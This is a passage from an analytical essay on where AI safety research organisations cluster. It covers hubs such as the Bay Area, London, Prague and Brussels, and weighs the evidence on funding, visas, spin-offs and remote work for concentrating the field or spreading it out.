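The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) opened in Paris in 2024. It grew out of a French network that ran short, intensive courses for students, and teaching is still a large part of its work. CeSIA produces the AI Safety Atlas, a free online textbook, and its staff have taught AI safety at leading French universities.

CeSIA also does technical research. In 2025 its researchers tested specialised filters that companies use to catch harmful requests to chatbots. They found that asking a general-purpose language model whether a request was harmful often worked better, although running a large model on every message costs more. In September 2025 CeSIA helped to organise an open letter asking governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, which Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed. SaferAI, another French nonprofit, rates how well AI companies manage risk.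 McAleese's technical list has no clear entry in France, partly because much of this work is teaching and policy.

The French government set up its own institute, INESIA, in January 2025, just before Paris hosted the global AI summit. Like the German institute in its first phase, INESIA draws on existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national laboratory for measurement and testing, and a government team that analyses digital platforms. France could start quickly with experienced people this way, but INESIA has no large research staff of its own, unlike the British institute. French evaluators do have a domestic developer to work with, the Paris company Mistral, which trains general-purpose models.

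### Brussels

Brussels matters mainly because of the European Commission's AI Office, which began work in 2024 and had more than 125 staff by 2025. McAleese lists it under policy, though some of its staff do technical work. One unit specialises in the safety of the most capable models and has hired people who can test them. The Commission generally recruits only EU citizens, so most British and American researchers are not eligible. A Czech or German researcher can take a public-sector AI safety job there without a visa.

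The AI Act has also created work for evaluators outside the Commission. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

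A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Bengio helped lead the drafting of its safety and security chapter. Companies that sign this chapter agree to have qualified outsiders test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable testers. The second exception could weaken the rule while there are few qualified evaluators, but it also gives new testing organisations a potential market.

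The AI Office also buys safety research. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Britain's AI Security Institute spends that much in about six weeks. Unlike the British institute, the Commission has the legal power to demand access to a model for evaluation, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Those experts don't need to live in Brussels, so the law could support evaluators in Paris, Berlin or Prague without making Brussels a large research hub.

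## Why the hubs formed where they did

The AI Office is in Brussels because the European Commission is there, but few other places in the field are so easy to explain. Five causes recur in the histories of the eight places: where a founder happened to live, existing strength in machine learning, a nearby frontier lab, a funder willing to pay for safety work, and immigration rules. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each mattered. "Decisive" means that without it the local field would probably not exist or would look very different.

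| Place | Founder's home | Machine learning | Frontier lab | Willing funder | Immigration rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | Minor at first | Helpful | Decisive | Decisive | A hindrance |
| Other US universities and Washington | Minor | Decisive for universities | None | Helpful | A hindrance |
| Britain | Decisive in Oxford | Helpful | Helpful | Decisive (government) | Mixed |
| Canada | Helpful | Decisive | None | Helpful, but late | Slight help |
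| Switzerland | Minor | Strong, few safety groups | Offices, little safety work | Little local effect | Minor |
| Prague | Decisive | Minor | None | Helpful | Help for EU citizens |
| Israel | Decisive | Helpful | Minor | Weak | No clear effect |
| Germany, Paris and Brussels | Minor | Strong, few safety groups | Minor | Scarce until 2026 | Decisive in Brussels |

Prague is the clearest case of a hub forming somewhere because it was the founder's home. After Oxford, Jan Kulveit started his research group in the city where he had studied, and little else about Prague would have drawn such a group there. Vanessa Kosoy and David Manheim have a similar role in Israel. Founders' homes hardly mattered in Washington, because people move there to be near the government.

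Canada's safety research grew out of its older strength in machine learning. When Yoshua Bengio turned to safety, he already had an institute in which to start LawZero. Oxford's safety research began without this advantage, because the Future of Humanity Institute started with philosophers. Strength in machine learning is also not enough by itself. Munich, Pittsburgh and Zurich have excellent computer science departments but very few specialist safety organisations.

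Having a frontier lab nearby mattered most in the Bay Area, where former OpenAI staff started several organisations. Prague had no frontier lab. Two frontier labs now have offices in Zurich, but the staff there mainly build models, so people who leave have no particular reason to start a safety nonprofit.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded the creation of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Germany had the science but few specialist funders. That started to change on 14 September 2026, when the technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund, a Berlin grant programme. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from an online grants platform, lists SAIGE, the German national network, among the grantees Beckers's foundation has supported since 2023.

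However, where a funder is based matters less than whom it funds. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2025, yet Switzerland has hardly any safety organisations. The Berlin fund has no geographic focus, and its foundation has also supported Apollo Research in London.

Immigration rules have rarely decided where a hub began. The Bay Area grew despite visa rules that many AI researchers in the United States consider a serious obstacle. Brussels is the exception. The European Commission generally hires only EU citizens, so its AI Office recruits from a different pool than employers in London or Berkeley do.

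### Spin-offs

These causes explain how a hub starts better than how it grows. The economist Steven Klepper, in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (2009), studied the growth of carmaking in Detroit and semiconductors in Silicon Valley by tracing where each firm's founders had worked before. He called a new firm a spin-off if a founder came from another firm in the same industry.

None of the first 69 American carmakers was in the Detroit area. Olds Motor Works started making cars there in 1901, and its former employees and business partners founded or supplied many other carmakers. By 1910 seven of the ten largest carmakers were nearby, with 65% of the market. Spin-offs made up 48% of the firms that started in the Detroit area, compared with 15% elsewhere. Of the 59 spin-offs from Detroit firms, 49 set up in the same area.

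Klepper's model explains how this could happen even if Detroit gave carmakers no advantage. Firms are either highly competent (H) or less competent (L). A would-be founder can expect a profit of Π_H or Π_L, plus a random amount between −½ and ½, and goes ahead if the total is not negative. A venture of type H therefore starts with probability Π_H + ½, and one of type L with probability Π_L + ½. People who leave an L firm can start only L firms. People who leave an H firm have a chance p of creating another H firm, so the probability that their venture starts is

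p(Π_H + ½) + (1 − p)(Π_L + ½)

If Π_H is 0.3, Π_L is −0.3 and p is one half, this comes to 50%, compared with 20% for someone leaving an L firm. Good firms therefore produce more spinoffs, and some of those are good enough to produce many of their own. Since founders stay where they know people, a single excellent firm can lead to many others in the same region.

Klepper found that the only firms in Detroit that lasted longer than firms elsewhere were spin-offs. Those that came from leading carmakers and started at the largest sizes were 87% less likely to close in a given year than comparable firms without that background. This is evidence against the main rival explanation, that a cluster helps every firm in it, for example by making skilled workers easier to find. If that were so, all kinds of firms in Detroit should have lasted longer.

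One result did not fit Klepper's model. Firms in Detroit produced spin-offs about 2.8 times as often as similar firms elsewhere, and firms in Silicon Valley 5.2 times as often. Something about the two places seems to have encouraged people to leave and start firms. Klepper suggests that in Silicon Valley it may have been California's refusal to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining or founding a competitor.

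### How well the theory fits AI safety

The Bay Area's recent history looks much like Detroit's. Of eight leading safety organisations that started there from 2021 to 2024, seven had at least one founder from a local institution. The sample is tiny, and it counts founders from UC Berkeley as well as from companies and nonprofits. OpenAI is the counterpart of Olds. Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Safe Superintelligence spun off from OpenAI, and METR spun off from ARC. California's law may have helped here too, since Anthropic's founders went straight from OpenAI to founding a direct competitor.

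Spin-offs also tend to do the same kind of work as the organizations they came from. In Silicon Valley, 92% of new makers of integrated circuits began with the most advanced type, which the early leader Fairchild had developed, compared with 47% elsewhere. Similarly, Anthropic trains large language models, as OpenAI does, and METR still does the kind of testing its team began at ARC.

Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, stress disagreements over strategy as a reason people leave. This fits Anthropic's split from OpenAI, but it fits METR less well, since a growing team can become independent without a quarrel.

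Google DeepMind, the oldest frontier lab, is based in London, but the city's best-known independent safety groups, Apollo and Conjecture, did not come from it. Some former DeepMind staff helped to build the government's AI Security Institute, and one co-founded Goodfire in San Francisco. In this respect, London is more like Dallas than Silicon Valley. Texas Instruments, in Dallas, consistently had a larger share of the semiconductor market than Fairchild, but it had far fewer spin-offs, and Dallas did not become another Silicon Valley.

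Academic founders often move much further than carmakers did. Founders in Berkeley and Prague came from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Shane Legg moved from Lugano to London. A university can therefore greatly influence the field without a hub forming around it.

The biggest difference from Klepper's clusters is that safety organisations move to the Bay Area from outside. Klepper found that the strongest firms were mostly home-grown, and saw little sign that the clusters had attracted them. MIRI and GiveWell both moved to the Bay Area, and the AI Security Institute opened an office there. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and now makes grants, moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and is building a campus there for more than 200 people, according to Manifund. These moves suggest that the location itself offers an advantage, probably access to staff, donors and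 labs.

Klepper's founders also needed to expect a profit, while most founders of safety nonprofits need a donor. A group with a good plan can leave a strong organisation and still fail to start if no funder knows them. Survival is a poor measure of a nonprofit's quality because a nonprofit can last as long as its donors remain patient. *Scaling Production*, a later paper that re-examines the rise of Detroit, notes that Klepper's analysis relied mainly on survival.

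### Who pays

Coefficient Giving provides most of the private funding. Manifund estimates that Coefficient gave $409 million in 2025 for work related to AI safety, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million. Those amounts are 72% and 6% of the total for all funders with an estimate for that year, which is about $566 million. The total counts some money twice because funders also give to one another.

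Government funding is harder to include. The British, American and Canadian safety institutes have combined annual budgets of roughly $109 million, four fifths of it British. Adding this to the private money would make governments' share of the total 16%, Coefficient's 61% and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 5%. But the institutes spend much of their money on their own staff rather than on grants. The calculation also leaves out ordinary public research funding, which pays for much of the safety work in German and Swiss universities.

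Funding is growing fast. Coefficient is allocating $1 billion in 2026 to all catastrophic risks, including biological ones. Manifund expects another $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By 1 November, however, the foundation had not published a list of its safety grants. All 15 jobs it was advertising were in San Francisco.

Most of this money goes to people the funders find themselves. Coefficient runs some open calls but usually looks for grantees through its own research, as do Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic. The funders that Manifund lists as taking general applications gave only about 7% of the 2025 total. This favors researchers who know grantmakers or work alongside people who do. BlueDot and Manifund make quick grants to strangers, but the sums are much smaller.

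### Where the money goes

Coefficient publishes no breakdown by location, and its public database omits some of its largest grants, including one of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research in Berkeley. Its grants to other hubs have been far smaller. For example, it gave Mila in Montreal $2 million over two years for safety research, and ETH Zurich $130,000 to test whether AI agents can break published defences. LISA, the shared office in London, received two grants worth about $1.6 million.

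The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) allows a better estimate. It lists every main recipient and the charity that receives the money on its behalf, but not where the recipient works. The table below totals the recommended amounts by the recipient's main base, inferred from its name, its receiving charity and public information. It leaves out four recipients that work on biology, which reduces the total from $34.3 million to $31.3 million. The last row covers individual researchers, remote groups and organisations without a clear base.

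| Main base | Recommended in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $16.7 million | 53% |
| United Kingdom | $2.8 million | 9% |
| Czech Republic | $949,000 | 3% |
| Switzerland | $400,000 | 1.3% |
| France | $311,000 | 1.0% |
| Germany | $251,000 | 0.8% |
| Israel | $222,000 | 0.7% |
| Canada | $101,000 | 0.3% |
| Kenya, Singapore and the Netherlands | $806,000 | 2.6% |
| Hard to place | $8.7 million | 28% |

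The American figure is a minimum, because many of the people and groups in the last row probably work in the United States. The list also includes policy, journalism and forecasting. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, classified the recipients by their recent work and estimated that about $29 million of the full $34.3 million went to AI.

This fund supports even the smallest hubs. The Czech Republic receives 3% of its money but has 1.7% of the technical staff on McAleese's list, and Israel's share of the money is also about twice its share of the staff. Canada receives the least relative to its staff, though its researchers have other sources of funding. The amounts going to the smallest hubs are still small. Seven Bay Area organizations (MIRI, Lightcone, Palisade Research, FAR.AI, METR, MATS and the Center for AI Safety) together received $6.1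 million, more than six times the Czech total.

The grants to Prague and Israel also depended on very few people. The fund divided its evaluators into three panels and let each recommend grants. A panel of three people recommended $689,000 of the $706,000 that Kulveit's group in Prague received, and all of the $82,000 that ALTER received in Israel. The main panel, with six members, recommended the other $17,000 for Kulveit's group. With a different panel, Kulveit's group might have received almost nothing that year.

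Some grants to groups elsewhere pass through Berkeley, where a nonprofit called the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative receives the fund's grants for the Oxford China Policy Lab and for ILINA, a Kenyan programme. The American nonprofit AshGro does the same for CORAL, Kosoy's group. These arrangements let small groups accept American donations without setting up their own charity.

Other funders restrict where applicants can work, which excludes researchers in Prague or Tel Aviv from some grants. The data company Mercor has offered $5 million for safety research, but only to people in the United States or Britain. AI Forge, an American government programme, pays about $1.5 million for a one-year project and accepts only American universities. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents.

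### Where researchers wanted to live in 2019

In September and October 2019, before most of today's safety organisations existed, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers about where they might move (*Skilled and Mobile*, 2021). They contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 replied. Respondents named every country they had more than a 25% chance of moving to within three years. Among those not already living in the country concerned, 58% named the United States, 35% the United Kingdom, 28% Canada, 25% Switzerland and 16% France.

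When asked what they would consider before moving, 91% of the researchers chose professional opportunities, 79% lifestyle and culture, 66% the political climate and 60% personal relationships. Just under half chose the ease of immigration. These answers help explain why the United States was so popular even though 69% of the researchers living there called visa problems a serious obstacle to good AI research. The figure was 44% in Britain, 29% in Canada, and between 10% and 18% in Switzerland, Germany, France and China.

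Switzerland was popular, placing fourth, and it had few visa complaints and already had excellent universities, but no cluster of safety nonprofits followed. Those advantages were not enough to form a hub because people can only move for an AI safety job if somebody has created one.

The survey is now dated, because it came before the pandemic, ChatGPT and the recent changes to American visas. Only 17% of those contacted replied, and they worked on machine learning in general.

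### Present visa rules

The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled workers. In September 2025 President Trump required a $100,000 payment for many new H-1B workers coming from abroad, and a year later he extended the requirement until September 2027. Employers do not currently have to pay it. National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) reports that a California court blocked it on 30 September 2026, after a Massachusetts court had done so. The government has appealed the Massachusetts decision and intends to collect the payment if the courts allow it.

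The payment still seems to have had a large effect. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, requests to bring in H-1B workers through American consulates fell by nearly 97% after the rule took effect. The White House presents this as a success, so it has no reason to understate the fall.

The Department of Homeland Security has proposed a separate fee, which the court rulings do not affect. Its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every application under the annual limit of roughly 85,000 visas. The fee was not in force in early December. American law exempts universities and nonprofit research organisations from the limit, so the fee would fall on companies such as Anthropic and Goodfire but not on MIT. Some safety nonprofits might also be exempt if they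 qualify as research organisations.

The lottery for these visas has already changed. Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026) reports that a job at the highest of four wage levels now gets four entries, while one at the lowest level gets one. This favours experienced staff at rich companies over junior researchers at start-ups.

Foreign students face uncertainty too. A new rule would have required many of them, and many visiting researchers, to apply for more time if they wanted to stay beyond four years. A court suspended it on 14 September 2026, the day before it was due to take effect (Pabian Law, 2026). American doctorates often take longer than four years, so the rule would affect many of the people university safety groups train.

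Britain and Canada have tried to attract researchers whom these rules discourage. Britain's Global Talent visa, which opened in 2020, does not require a job offer, so researchers can arrive before choosing an employer, or work independently. In 2025 the government added a £54 million fund to help universities and institutes recruit from abroad. Canada has had a fast route for specialist technology workers since 2017, with a two-week target for work permit decisions. Its 2025 budget promised C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from other countries, as well as a quicker route for H-1B visa holders.

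Britain is better placed to benefit because it has more AI safety employers for newcomers to join. Canada's offers would help university research most, along with LawZero if it keeps growing. None of the offers is specific to AI safety.

### Access to unreleased models

Safety researchers increasingly need to see how a company trains and uses its models, as well as what the models can do. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

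METR, Transluce and Goodfire are in the Bay Area, close to both companies, and Apollo is in London. None of the four is based in Canada or in one of the smaller hubs.

The companies may have chosen the most experienced testers, so this does not prove that distance kept other groups out. But these groups gained that experience partly because they were close to the labs, and METR's founder had worked at one. Giving outsiders an employee's access also requires trust, which is easier to build between people who have worked together or meet often. If such agreements become common, evaluators near the labs will learn things that others cannot, which will make them better candidates for the next agreement.

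The British government opened its San Francisco office for similar reasons. Its recent difficulty in getting Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 shows that a nearby office may not be enough when national security is involved. Irregular's success in Israel shows that a distant evaluator can still win work from the labs if it has a rare skill.

### What the smaller hubs depend on

AI safety research in Israel draws its people locally but relies on the larger hubs for almost everything else. ALTER expects its basic budget to come mainly from Coefficient Giving and matching grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Most of CORAL's grants and Irregular's customers also come from Britain or the United States. The university groups depend less on the larger hubs.

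Prague depends mostly on donors and colleagues. Kulveit's group was due to receive $706,000 in 2025, but $306,000 of that was a promise to match other donations, so the group first had to find more donors. Kulveit also offered new staff the choice of working in London or the Bay Area. This makes it easier to recruit people who will not move to Prague, but each person who chooses another city does not add to the local community.

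Swiss universities have steady public funding, but graduates who want to work on safety full time have few local employers. Even Lakera, the best-known company, was partly based in San Francisco. Germany is in a similar position, though the planned national institute could provide jobs.

A hub can depend less on the others if its own government funds it, as in Canada. LawZero began with private donations but will now depend mainly on Canadian and German public money, and it has chosen Berlin rather than San Francisco or London for its new office.

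## Whether the field should spread out

Donors and governments could do much more to build up the smaller hubs, but people in the field disagree about whether they should. Some think researchers do their best work close to one another and to the frontier labs. Others think the field loses good people and ideas by expecting everyone to move to the same few cities. Hardly anyone has tested these claims on AI safety organisations, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

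### The case for concentration

When a researcher moves to Berkeley, everyone already there gains a possible colleague, adviser or co-founder, and they lose one if that researcher leaves. An expensive city can therefore be the best place for each researcher as long as the others stay.

People who work near each other hear about new results, including failed experiments, long before anyone publishes them. They can also change jobs without moving house, a point that came up in the debate over MIRI's move. And they can build the trust that labs look for in outside evaluators.

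These benefits depend on frequent meetings. One participant in a 2022 debate suggested defining a hub as a place where any two people can easily meet every week. Boston, New York and Washington are too far apart to count as one hub by this test, while London and Oxford are much closer.

The debate began with a proposal to centre American effective altruism on the East Coast, which has more leading universities and is closer to Europe. Even its author thought that existing AI safety organisations might be better off in the Bay Area, and several commenters thought AI was reason enough to keep the main hub there. Another commenter disagreed, noting that DeepMind was mostly in London and that one ranking of the top 20 universities for AI research included only one in the Bay Area.

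### What a study of inventors found

Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, tried to measure the benefits of working near others in the same field. He followed 109,846 inventors through American patents filed between 1971 and 2007, and defined a cluster as the inventors in one field in one city. The basic equation was

log(patents) = β × log(cluster size) + controls

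Here "patents" is the number an inventor files in a year. The controls account for each inventor's usual output, so people who would be productive anywhere don't inflate the estimated effect of cluster size. Moretti estimated β at 0.0676. Doubling the size of a cluster would then multiply an inventor's output by 2^0.0676, an increase of about 5%.

The equation alone can't show that the cluster causes the extra patents. Inventors might move to large clusters just as their careers are taking off, or a local subsidy might both attract inventors and pay for more inventions. Moretti used two further tests to rule out these explanations. In a comment under the same title, Wiebe (2026) found a serious error in each test.

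The first test followed inventors who changed cities. If clusters matter, people who move to a larger one should file more patents afterwards. The original calculation left out the change in cluster size from the move, and when Wiebe included it, he found no effect. The second test predicted changes in a cluster's size from the number of inventors in other cities, which a local subsidy should not affect. A coding error made the program compare different cities instead of different years in the same city. After Wiebe corrected this, the result was no longer statistically significant. The journal that published Moretti's article accepted Wiebe's comment, though journals almost never publish such criticism of their own articles, according to *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026).

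Clusters may still be useful despite Wiebe's results. Inventors in larger clusters file more patents, and the data may record some moves wrongly, which could hide a real effect. He also found that the link between size and output is much stronger in the largest clusters, which would favour the Bay Area if the link were causal. However, his appendix shows that citations per patent fall by roughly 4% to 8% for every doubling in cluster size. This may be because firms in large clusters file more weak patents to use in lawsuits.

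Wiebe's list of ten problems does not cover all of Moretti's evidence. In Rochester, New York, the decline of the camera company Kodak shrank the local cluster, and inventors at other firms there became less productive. But Rochester is a single city that was losing its main employer, and these inventors may have become less productive for reasons other than the shrinking cluster.

Wiebe began replicating Moretti's study for Coefficient Giving. According to Wiebe's *Moretti replication published in AER*, the foundation relied on the study as its main evidence about technology clusters for its housing grants. Wiebe now advises readers not to let the study change their minds much.

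Even a sound estimate would be hard to apply to AI safety. Patents give companies ownership of inventions, while safety researchers mostly give their results away or use them inside a company. Some of their most useful work shows that a safeguard fails. Counting their papers would not show whether they had made AI safer. The patent data also end in 2007, before video calls became a normal part of research. The study has about 180 inventors for every person on Stephen McAleese's list of technical safety staff, so a pattern across whole industries may not hold among a few hundred people who often know each other.

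A comparison within the field would be more relevant. One commenter suggested comparing similar organisations in the Bay Area and Britain, such as OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind, because some people have worked in both places. Another replied that there are too few organisations for reliable statistics, and that donors learn more from an organisation's research than from its location.

### The case for more hubs

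New graduates can move to Berkeley or London fairly easily, but people with children, a mortgage or a partner's job to consider often can't. Advocates of more hubs think this keeps many of them out of the field. In *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy described entering AI safety as their most complicated career change. That is a small group, and location is only one possible reason the change was complicated.

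Experienced people may also be the ones the field needs most. One review of hiring found shortages of senior mentors, managers and grantmakers. It also estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the number of technical staff McAleese counted in 2025. So a new hub would do more good by creating jobs for experienced people than by running another course for students.

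Concentration also exposes the field to one country's politics. A change in American visa rules or a dispute between the US government and a lab can affect most of the field at once. Organisations in several countries would give researchers somewhere else to go, and they could advise governments that rarely hear from researchers in Berkeley. One recent proposal suggests a new hub in Seoul, because South Korean companies make essential parts for AI computers. It also suggests new groups in EU countries without one, such as Estonia and Romania, because every member state helps make EU law.

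The Bay Area's high cost of living is a weaker reason to move to the obvious alternatives. The East Coast proposal conceded that New York was even more expensive, and a critic replied that if cost mattered so much, everyone should move to the countryside.

### Starting a hub

Most proposals begin with a shared office for new organisations, independent researchers, student groups and people who work remotely for employers elsewhere. Such an office is difficult to open before there are people to use it. A leading advocate adds that the people capable of running one could be doing other valuable work, and that a successful office might do harm if it kept people away from places where they would achieve more.

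Habryka and Pace's *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) reports that Lightcone's shared office in Berkeley cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors, not counting staff time. About 500 to 600 people used it at least once. Pace saw few new projects come out of it, except among people who had long known each other, although members told him of benefits he had not noticed. Berkeley had other places to meet, so an office might make more difference in a city with none, and it would cost less in a smaller city.

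Another plan is to send experienced organisers to cities without a hub for three to six months. Each would work with a paid local leader, who would own the project from the start. The plan's author founded a hub in Lisbon as an outsider and cites Singapore as another example. A critic answered that a hub depends on local knowledge and contacts, and that experienced organisers could advise local groups without moving.

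### Would a new hub add researchers or only move them?

A new hub helps much more if it brings in people who would otherwise have stayed in other careers than if it only changes where existing researchers live. Training programmes have the best data on how people enter the field, but the data are poor. In 2026 an evaluation specialist reviewed the published results of 17 programmes. None had compared its graduates with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their figures.

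LASR Labs, a London programme, reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but some would surely have done so anyway. In a MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were already determined to enter the field. MATS responds that it mainly aims to speed up people's progress. In its survey, 24% of alumni thought the programme had brought forward a publication by at least a month. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and those who did were judging their own progress.

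The specialist proposed comparing applicants who barely got a place with those who barely missed one. Selection scores are unreliable enough that the two groups should be similar, so any later difference in their careers would probably be due to the programme. Funders could similarly compare cities that received money for an office with cities that narrowly missed out, but they would need to open many more offices for the comparison to be informative.

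Hubs are hard to judge without such a comparison, and London's main shared office, LISA, is an example. It opened in September 2023, and its early residents included Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact and several training programmes. According to LISA's strategy, London had plenty of talent but little shared infrastructure. The office may have helped these groups grow, but we can't tell from a list of residents what they would have done without it. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, has credited MATS with Apollo's existence. BlueDot has since moved its headquarters to San Francisco.

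People leave small hubs as well. Members of the rationalist community noticed years ago that the best organisers of local groups often wanted jobs at Bay Area organisations and moved there. The plan to send organisers abroad allows for the possibility that capable local leaders will leave for London or San Francisco. It also aims for at least five people from each city to win fellowships or AI safety jobs, many of which would be elsewhere. A hub could meet this target and add researchers to the field while remaining very small.

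Established organisations also expand towards the larger hubs. GovAI, which began in Oxford, opened a London office in 2025 and plans a larger presence in Washington.

### Does distance produce different ideas?

Advocates of more hubs argue that British and Bay Area researchers already have different priorities, and that both benefit from the debate. Prague's work on gradual disempowerment and Vanessa Kosoy's learning theory in Israel are also unlike most research in Berkeley. But neither developed in isolation, since Jan Kulveit came to Prague from Oxford and MIRI supported early work on Kosoy's theory. People who already have unusual ideas may also be more willing than others to work outside the main hubs.

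Oliver Habryka's messages in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* describe pressure to conform in Berkeley. Several influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts or take disciplinary action over them, including one about how little OpenAI seemed to care about alignment. None of them had posted a rebuttal. Many researchers had also told him that they thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley, though he did not know whether their work had improved. This is one well-placed person's account. He was disillusioned at the time and suspected that he was partly rationalising his dislike of how his community had changed.

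If the pressure comes from a hub's size, new hubs will develop it too as they grow. One organiser found Boston more relaxed than the Bay Area, where access to the best offices showed who belonged to the inner circle. The organiser expected Boston to become more like the Bay Area if it grew as large.

Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development* argues more broadly that people in a few rich cities may build AI that serves others badly. Its best example is from medical AI, where one review found that 71% of the patient data used to train diagnostic models came from California, Massachusetts or New York. This is a good reason to collect data from more places, but researchers can do that without moving.

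New hubs would also have to raise most of their money from the funders that support the existing ones. One critic looked at the staff of the main AI safety funders and found almost nobody who had learned grantmaking on related subjects outside the effective altruist community. Groups in different cities might still propose similar projects if they all had to persuade the same few people.

### Can remote work replace a hub?

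In 2023 Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu compared remote and local teams across 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications. Remote teams were less likely to produce breakthroughs, meaning work that later researchers cite without also citing the older work behind it. Members of remote teams often shared technical tasks, but were less likely to develop ideas together. This is a concern for a young field whose researchers are still working out which questions to ask. However, the study did not assign teams at random, so remote teams may have differed from local ones in other ways.

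In an experiment published in 2022, Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly assigned pairs of people to work in the same room or over video, and gave them five minutes to think of creative uses for an everyday product. The pairs on video had fewer ideas but were no worse at choosing the best one. This suggests that meeting in person matters most at the start of a project, though a five-minute exercise is a poor model of a year-long research project.

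Nicholas Bloom and two colleagues studied 1,612 employees of a Chinese travel company, randomly choosing some to work from home two days a week. Resignations fell by a third, and performance reviews over the next two years were no worse. These employees still saw their colleagues on the other three days, so the result is weak evidence of how remote work would affect a researcher in Lisbon whose whole team is in Berkeley.

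Remote teams have done good work in AI safety, including the first infra-Bayesian agent and *Gradual Disempowerment*. Building the agent meant turning an existing theory into code, which is the kind of task remote teams seem to handle well. *Gradual Disempowerment* is stronger evidence for remote work because it is almost entirely conceptual.

Many researchers work remotely and travel to workshops and retreats. A local office can give remote workers company and a place to concentrate, though their closest colleagues will still be somewhere else.

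### Are researchers too close to the companies?

Some people who assess frontier labs used to work there, hope to work there or have friends there. Many training programmes use lab staff as mentors. Two of the nonprofits' main donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also invested in Anthropic. A researcher with such ties might soften a critical report unasked. Habryka went further, arguing that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably sped up the technology they feared.

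The usual reply is that outsiders can't find faults in a model they are not allowed to see. Britain's AI Security Institute could find weaknesses in GPT-5 before its release only because OpenAI gave it access, and METR's work inside Anthropic also depends on good relations with the company.

People also disagree about whether to take jobs at the labs. In the comments on *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, one reader argued that the fewer safety-minded people want to work at OpenAI, the more useful each of them would be there. Another replied that junior staff have almost no power to change the company, while employing a few token safety researchers would benefit it.

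Moving away from San Francisco would loosen researchers' social ties to the AI labs but not their financial ones. Irregular, which tests models, works in Israel but depends on the labs for its income, while a Berkeley professor with a government grant can criticise them without losing any income.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the financial ties matter a great deal. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues had some auditors assigned to factories at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they inspected polluted less. AI evaluators could work under similar rules in any city. The OpenAI Foundation's expected safety grants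 would instead make more researchers depend on money from a frontier lab, wherever they live.
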